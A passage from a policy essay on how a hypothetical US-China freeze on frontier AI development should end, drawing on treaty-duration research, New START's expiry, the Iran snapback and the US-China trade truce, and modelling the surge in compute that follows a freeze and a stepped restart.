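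Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, because such clauses have caused disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

### Five years against a breakout that takes months

Five years looks much too long for a freeze between two close rivals. In Gan's main case, both governments gain from a freeze only until month 18.9, because growing computing power makes a secret advance quicker. His equations imply that the time a follower needs to overtake a stopped leader falls from 5.74 months after two years to about 3.5 months after three years, about 2 months after four years, and just over 1 month after five years.

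So at some point in the third year, the follower could overtake the leader in less than Finke's notice period. A government that discovered the cheating and could respond only by withdrawing would still be observing the limits when it lost its lead. General treaty law allows a quicker response, because a party to a two-country treaty may suspend it after a serious breach by the other. But the usual procedure requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency, so an AI agreement should set its own faster timetable for responding to breaches.

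The test is harder for a freeze to pass than for Finke's cap, under which the leader can keep improving its models through better data and algorithms. That makes a large difference in Gan's model, where a follower that catches up has nobody to copy and can't overtake a leader that puts just 0.86 percent of its computing power into research. A five-year term may be reasonable for a limit that slows both countries without stopping them, if each can see what the other is doing, but the term for a complete stop should be closer to one year.

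### Why governments choose agreements that end

Governments that agree to a short term have to bargain again soon, and they often accept that. *The Continent of International Law*, a book by Barbara Koremenos, reports that the typical agreement in her random sample has an end date. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements have one, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

Koremenos (2001) explains this in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* with a model in which governments don't know at first how an agreement will divide its benefits. They find out once it is in force, then renegotiate. The more uncertain the division is, the more they gain from a limited term. Her later article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* treats an end date as insurance. She found that finite terms were more common where governments were more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less common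 where such terms were burdensome to use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how an agreement with a fixed initial term can work. In the 1960s, several countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to renounce them permanently because they couldn't tell how the treaty would affect their security and their nuclear industries. The treaty was therefore given an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 its members made it permanent.

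Renegotiation is less useful when there is a lot of "noise", which in Koremenos's model means changes in the parties' fortunes that the agreement did not cause. If the American lead in AI narrowed during a freeze, officials might blame the freeze, smuggled chips or a clever Chinese training method, and twelve months of evidence would hardly be enough to show which was responsible. A short AI deal would still protect both governments against a bad bargain, but they might not learn much from it about how to design a better one.

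### Four ways to end a deal

Negotiators can choose what happens if they fail to agree on anything further. The choice decides who can afford to wait.

| How the deal ends | If the talks stall | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic lapse | The limits end | The side that expects to win a race |
| Automatic renewal unless a party objects | The limits continue | The side that the limits favour |
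| Renewal by vote | The limits end | The side that needs the deal less, which can charge for its vote |
| Release when safety conditions are met | The limits continue | The side that the limits favour, which can keep disputing the evidence |

If an agreement renews automatically, a party that wants to end it must act publicly and take the blame. This can keep the agreement in force while governments are indifferent to it, but it won't stop a government that has decided to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty would have continued after 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty at the earliest possible date.

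Safety conditions for ending a freeze fit the purpose of an AI deal best, but they also attract the most manipulation. It comes both from companies that want to resume work and from a government that benefits from the freeze and can keep asking for more studies. The problem is worse in a two-country deal because no neutral majority can overrule either side.

It isn't clear which country the limits on AI would favour. In Gan's model, they favour the leading country, while Donald Trump thinks a slowdown would help China. If both governments believe they would win a race, both will be happy to let the agreement expire.

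### New START's lapse

The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed a single extension of up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. In theory, that gave the two countries until 2026 to negotiate a successor.

They made little use of the time. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't allow American inspections while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both countries said they were still observing the limits.

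In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026 and called for a "new, improved, and modernised Treaty" (The Siasat Daily, *Russia, US agree nuclear arms talks need to start soon*). He wanted China to join, but Beijing refused. Negotiators reportedly discussed observing the old limits informally for six months while they talked, but Lewis and Stein (2026) saw little agreement on what a future deal might contain (*(Just Like) New START is Over*). Six months after the expiry there was still no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started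 'Yesterday'*).

The expiry clause let Trump end the limits by doing nothing, and he could present the lapse as a step towards something better. Withdrawal would have required him to give notice and name an extraordinary event. The clause was not the only problem, since the war in Ukraine would have damaged any arms treaty. The five-year extension also produced no successor, because nothing in the treaty required the parties to start work on one.

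### The return of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return by default if any participant reported serious non-compliance. Western governments had feared that once the Security Council lifted the sanctions, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231 therefore restored them 30 days after a report unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The right to use this mechanism, which diplomats called "snapback", would expire on 18 October 2025.

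Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium, but the two sides reached no agreement. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Security Council's 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes, and the sanctions came back into force on the night of 27 September.

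Snapback solved the problem of the veto, but its expiry date meant the Europeans had to use their strongest threat by October or lose it, even if the talks were promising. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, also rejected the procedure as invalid, so they didn't accept the sanctions that had legally returned.

An AI deal could use a similar clause to restore penalties, such as chip controls that one side had loosened as part of the bargain. Restoring them wouldn't undo a breach, because the forbidden model would still exist.

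### The trade truce

The United States and China have repeatedly renewed a temporary trade truce. In May 2025 they paused most of their new tariffs for 90 days. They extended the truce by 90 days in August, and then by a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, that October. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension, until 10 January 2027, while the governments explored "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China announced the extension on 9 November, a day before the old deadline (The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months*, 2026).

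Without that step, China would have restored an additional 24 percent tariff on American goods, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Both sides would lose from a lapse, which probably explains why they keep renewing the truce. They don't need renewals of the same length, though. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року* (2026) reports that Washington had first considered three to six months and Beijing wanted longer. It also quotes Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's Foreign Ministry, who said China could accept two months because the United States couldn't end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in that time.

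The truce has lasted through disputes over farm purchases and chips, which suggests that the two governments can keep a short arrangement going. It also depends heavily on the two leaders. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the latest extension wouldn't have happened without talks between the two sides, and that Trump has less room to deliver on promises since the midterms.

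Repeated short renewals suit tariffs better than they would suit AI. A suspended tariff changes little between November and January. But if computing power doubles every six months, a two-month extension of an AI freeze adds about 26 percent to the computing power that companies can use when it ends. Officials who kept postponing the decision, as the trade negotiators do, would face a harder decision each time.

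### The surge at expiry

Computing power doubles every six months, so companies come out of an 18-month freeze with eight times as much as they had when it began. They can use the new chips to serve customers during the freeze, then quickly move them to research when it ends.

Eight times the computing power makes research less than eight times as fast. Gan assumes that progress doubles when research compute quadruples, so research would be about 2.8 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes progress five times as fast, which implies that eight times the compute would make it about 4.3 times as fast.

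*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper to Gan's, gives a formula for what happens if a developer pauses and then resumes at full speed. Take Gan's 18-month path from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and put a freeze of *d* months at the very start. The whole journey then takes

12 × log₂(2^(18/12) + 2^(*d*/12) − 1) months, including the freeze.

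| Length of freeze | Computing power at the end | Time from restart to the final stage | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 18 months | 8 times | 8.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | 1,024 times | 1 month | 43 months |

An 18-month freeze delays the final stage by less than nine months. A five-year freeze delays it by more than three and a half years, but once the freeze ends, everything that would have taken 18 months happens in one month. The last row is speculative because it assumes that chip production keeps doubling for five years, and nobody knows whether it could.

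A faster restart isn't necessarily more dangerous. In the companion paper's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start cuts that risk by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing about safety, because the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model already in use.

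This result assumes that a given improvement is equally risky whether it takes a month or a week, which seems too optimistic. People would have less time to test each new system and to find and fix problems, and the two countries would be watching each other accelerate. If speed itself adds danger, the surge could cancel some of the freeze's benefit.

### Restarting in steps

The obvious remedy is to release the extra computing power gradually. The companion paper models a strict version called a "replay", in which a developer resumes with only as much research compute as it would have had without the pause. If research used half of the developer's computing power before the pause, it would use 12.5 percent after a 12-month pause and 6.25 percent after an 18-month one. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research.

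With the replay, a 12-month pause delays every later milestone by 12 months instead of about five. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a pause spent on safety research is followed by a replay, and 20 percent if a similar pause ends with a return to the full research share. The calculation covers one developer with no rival, so it offers little evidence about whether two governments would keep to the schedule.

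The parties would have to agree on how fast to raise the limits on computing power after a freeze. If available computing power doubles every six months, limits that double every three months would take 12 months to catch up after a 12-month freeze. If the limits double every month, they would catch up in about two and a half months.

A slow, stepped restart also needs more inspection than a full freeze, because inspectors can no longer treat every large training run as suspicious and have to tell a permitted run from one that is twice the allowed size. Companies could again disguise forbidden work as safety research, and countries outside the deal would keep catching up.

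Even so, a stepped restart would probably be worth having. A leader that has resumed development, even slowly, is harder to overtake than one that has stopped, so each side has less to fear from cheating than it did during the freeze. But the steps must be in the original agreement, because once the freeze has lapsed, neither government is bound, and the one that expects to win a race won't agree to a slow start.

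### How the invented deal ends

The terms below are the author's illustration and not a real proposal.

- **Lapse.** The freeze ends after twelve months without a vote. Talks on a successor begin in the first month. By month nine, a joint panel of scientists reports on what evidence would justify relaxing a longer limit.
- **One short extension.** If the two governments have signed a successor by the last day, the freeze continues for up to 120 days while they approve it.
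- **Stepped restart.** Otherwise, all the limits return to their original levels on the day the freeze ends. They double at the start of each following month and disappear after five months.
- **Withdrawal.** Either government may leave on two months' notice if it names the extraordinary event that requires it. The other is free of the limits on the same day.
- **Breaches.** The 45-day timetable for a suspected breach applies until the last limit has gone.

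By the fifth month of the restart, companies may train new models with up to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and each researcher may sign 80 experiment plans a week. These limits are 16 times the original ones, while installed computing power will have grown only about sevenfold since the freeze began, so removing the compute caps should change little.

A lapse suits this deal because Trump is unlikely to sign one that continues by default, and because each renewal would make the freeze harder to keep. But Washington could stall and wait for the deal to lapse. The stepped restart makes stalling less attractive, because limits would then rise over five months before an open race. The panel does a small part of the job Finke gives his organisation. It can't release anyone from the freeze, because twelve months is too short to develop a safety test that both governments would trust.

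The notice period is half of Finke's because the governments might not discover an outsider's data centre until it was half built. There is no snapback clause because the right to match a suspected gain already lets the injured side respond without asking anyone else, and that right lasts at least as long as the limits do.

If the freeze ends in late July 2028, the restart finishes in late December, a few weeks before the next American president takes office. Congress's joint resolution would have to cover and fund those extra months as well as the possible extension. If the governments signed a successor agreement but Congress failed to approve it, the restart would run into the spring of 2029, and the new president could abandon it.

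The limit on experiment plans remains the weakest part. A researcher who signs 80 plans a week can't think hard about many of them, so in practice automated AI research would resume before the restart was over.
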